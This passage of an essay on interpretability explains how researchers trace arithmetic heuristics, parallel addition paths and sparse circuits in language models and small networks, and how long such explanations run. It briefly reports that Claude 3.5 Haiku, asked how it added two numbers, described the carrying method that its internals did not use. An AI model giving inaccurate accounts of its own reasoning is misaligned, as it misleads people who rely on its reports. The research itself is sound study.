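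The researchers identified the parts of the model that mattered by replacing their activity with activity recorded on other problems, such as "21 + 17 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text, and layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. When the researchers held everything outside this circuit at its average activity, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer. The test included only problems that the full model gets right.

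In each of the 16 later layers, about 200 neurons were enough for each operation. Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the inputs is even or falls within a certain range. Each rule adds a little support, and the model gives the answer with the most support. For 226 − 68, a rule for results from 150 to 180 and another for results ending in 8 would together give the most support to 158, 168 and 178, and further rules could decide between them. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

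A program matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. The researchers then disabled all the neurons matched to one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. It didn't fall further partly because several rules support each answer.

Writing one line for each neuron would take 3,200 lines, or more than 60 pages, for addition alone. That is much shorter than a table of all sums up to 1,000, which has about 500,000 entries, but far longer than the method children learn. A reader also could not tell from the list which problems the model gets wrong. On average, more rules applied to those problems than to the ones it gets right, although the researchers had expected few to apply. The rules' total support for the right answer was slightly lower.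 Predicting a mistake would therefore require knowing the strength of every rule as well as its content.

Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule, so another classification might give a shorter list. They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. Its rules accumulated gradually from the earliest snapshot they examined, at 23,000 steps, and they found no other method that the rules later replaced. This model seems to have kept building on its early rules, whereas the small network's memorised answers disappeared during training.

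### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is around 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, only one of them, 95, ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

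The part that combines a final 6 with a final 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced it with the part for two final 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. Such reuse shortens an account of the whole model, because one small mechanism serves many situations. The researchers did not explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

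This picture is much simpler than a list of 3,200 neurons, partly because the researchers grouped related features by hand and left out connections with little influence. The two studies also examined different models, but both found that the models combine rough and partial rules instead of following the school method.

### What the features leave unexplained

Most neurons take part in several unrelated tasks, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for the model's neurons and traced that instead. The replacement consists of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. It is related to the sparse autoencoder, whose disappointing results Hendrycks and Hiscott cite as evidence against the field.

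The replacement does not reproduce the original exactly, and errors can build up from layer to layer. If each of 20 layers preserved 95 per cent of the information and the losses multiplied, only 36 per cent would be left. To prevent this, the researchers correct the error at every layer. Nobody can interpret these corrections, and they vary from one prompt to the next. The researchers also copy the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. The resulting explanation covers one prompt and only part of the calculation.

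The researchers estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even in those cases, they say they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They check their explanations by intervening in the original model. For example, the model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, though the researchers also found signs of a shortcut that bypasses it.

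A diagram for a single prompt may fit on a page, but it relies on a dictionary of 30 million features. If each feature had a five-word label, the labels would fill 1,500 books of 100,000 words each.

### Networks trained to have few connections

Researchers can also change the training so that the network is easier to explain. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). The strictest setting left about one weight in 1,000 nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

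They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could perform it to a given standard while all the other parts stayed fixed at their average activity. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the parts in a circuit severely impaired the task, so the rest of the model could not perform it adequately without them.

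The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes (such as neurons or attention channels) and 9 connections, and performs the task almost perfectly. An early layer detects whether a token is a quotation mark and, in a separate channel, which kind it is. At the end of the text, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its kind. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and 32 of these play no part in the task. Some of the nodes also have other meanings in ordinary code, so this description is exact only for this task.

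Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, decides whether a list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. From this explanation, the researchers predicted that the method should fail on long lists, an error they had not seen before. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give the same average, 0.2, as one among 5. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

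Gao and colleagues call models with this constraint extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. With a fixed total number of weights, keeping fewer of them nonzero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger networks with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions. One reason is that the choice of which connections to keep also stores information, and each tenfold increase in the possible positions adds about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight. But the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits this clear.

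They also tried to use a sparse network to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse network together with translators that convert each network's internal activity into the other's at every layer. The results are preliminary. If the method works on large models, researchers could use it to explain ordinary networks.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. In an ordinary model, the same weight can do something different in each of many circuits. But explaining every weight separately is not compact, because the full explanation is at least as long as the list of weights.

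### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has worked longest on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. At each step, the network combines the new number with its units' values from the previous step. The table describes the three networks that ARC discusses in detail.

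| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of a version built by hand | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 units instead of 16 | Partial |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. In the hand-built version, one unit ends up holding the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the other holds the amount by which the first exceeds the second, with negative amounts set to zero. For 3 and then 5, the units hold 2 and 0, so the network chooses the first position.

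The trained network does almost the same, but in some cases it weighs the two numbers unequally, by about one part in 2,000, so it gives the wrong answer when they are nearly equal. ARC used this imbalance to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Confirming such a low rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. The explanation takes about 40 bits in surprise accounting, compared with 320 bits for the weights at 32 bits each.

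ARC reached this result by checking every combination of active and inactive units, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with sequence length. In the network with 432 weights, 16 units can each be active or inactive at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2^160 combinations, though many may never occur. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the work.

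In the largest of the three, ARC looked for groups of units that depend little on the others. Suppose the sequence begins 3, 9, 5. After the 9, unit 2 holds 3, the largest earlier number, and unit 4 holds 6, the amount by which 9 exceeds it. Their sum, 9, is the largest number so far. When the 5 arrives, unit 7 holds 4, the gap between the largest number and the latest one. Unit 6 holds 0, which is what that gap would be without the 9. So 5 is not the largest number but would be without the 9, which makes it the second-largest.

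A fifth unit leaves out the number that came two places before the latest one. ARC extended the idea to all ten positions in a hand-built version, but ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to that design. Eleven units remain unexplained, most of them densely connected. The descriptions of the other five are approximate, and ARC has not worked out how much their errors matter.

Martin Keane, one of the readers who took up the problem, examined which units are active at each step. Once that pattern is known, the remaining steps combine into a single linear calculation. He describes the network's internal state as moving along a spiral, with the angle recording a number's position. Another reader could predict about 99 per cent of the variation in four units' activity from the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared.

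ARC's challenge is to calculate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as sampling does. Keane thought he was getting close but was not sure he had followed the instructions.

### Easy tasks and different standards

A network with 226,000 weights has an explanation that needs only ten numbers, while one with 432 weights still lacks a complete explanation. Size is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain, although researchers count different things as an explanation in the two cases.

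Nanda and colleagues chose the strength of each circle so that their formula fitted the network's outputs, whereas ARC wants the accuracy to follow from the weights alone. The difference matters little for 12,769 problems, which a computer can check in moments, but a great deal when nobody can test every input. Judged by explained variation alone, the account of four units in the 432-weight network would look about as good as the account of modular addition. The wrong formula explained 75 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's outputs, which is a reason to ask for more than explained variation.

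Errors make ARC's standard harder to meet. The network for modular addition answers almost every problem correctly, so an account of how it adds covers nearly everything it does. The 432-weight network is wrong in 4.7 per cent of cases, and an account of its accuracy has to include the flaws that cause these errors. The same difficulty arises with Llama3-8B, whose rules explain its successes better than its failures.

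The choice of tasks favours short explanations. Researchers could write a correct program for most of these tasks themselves, so they knew roughly what to look for. Gao and colleagues analysed three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Lindsey and colleagues present mainly their successes. These cases show that training can produce compact mechanisms, but we cannot infer from them how common such mechanisms are in everything a language model does. Even a network trained on an easy task can be hard to explain. A few lines of code can find the second-largest number, but how the trained network finds it is still partly unknown.

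Partial explanations can be useful even when they fall well short of ARC's standard. For example, an account with seven nodes was enough to predict that a model would misjudge long lists. Explanations of current language models are far from meeting the standard. According to *Returning to ARC*, people can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems by running it, but they cannot predict the rate by analysing how it works.
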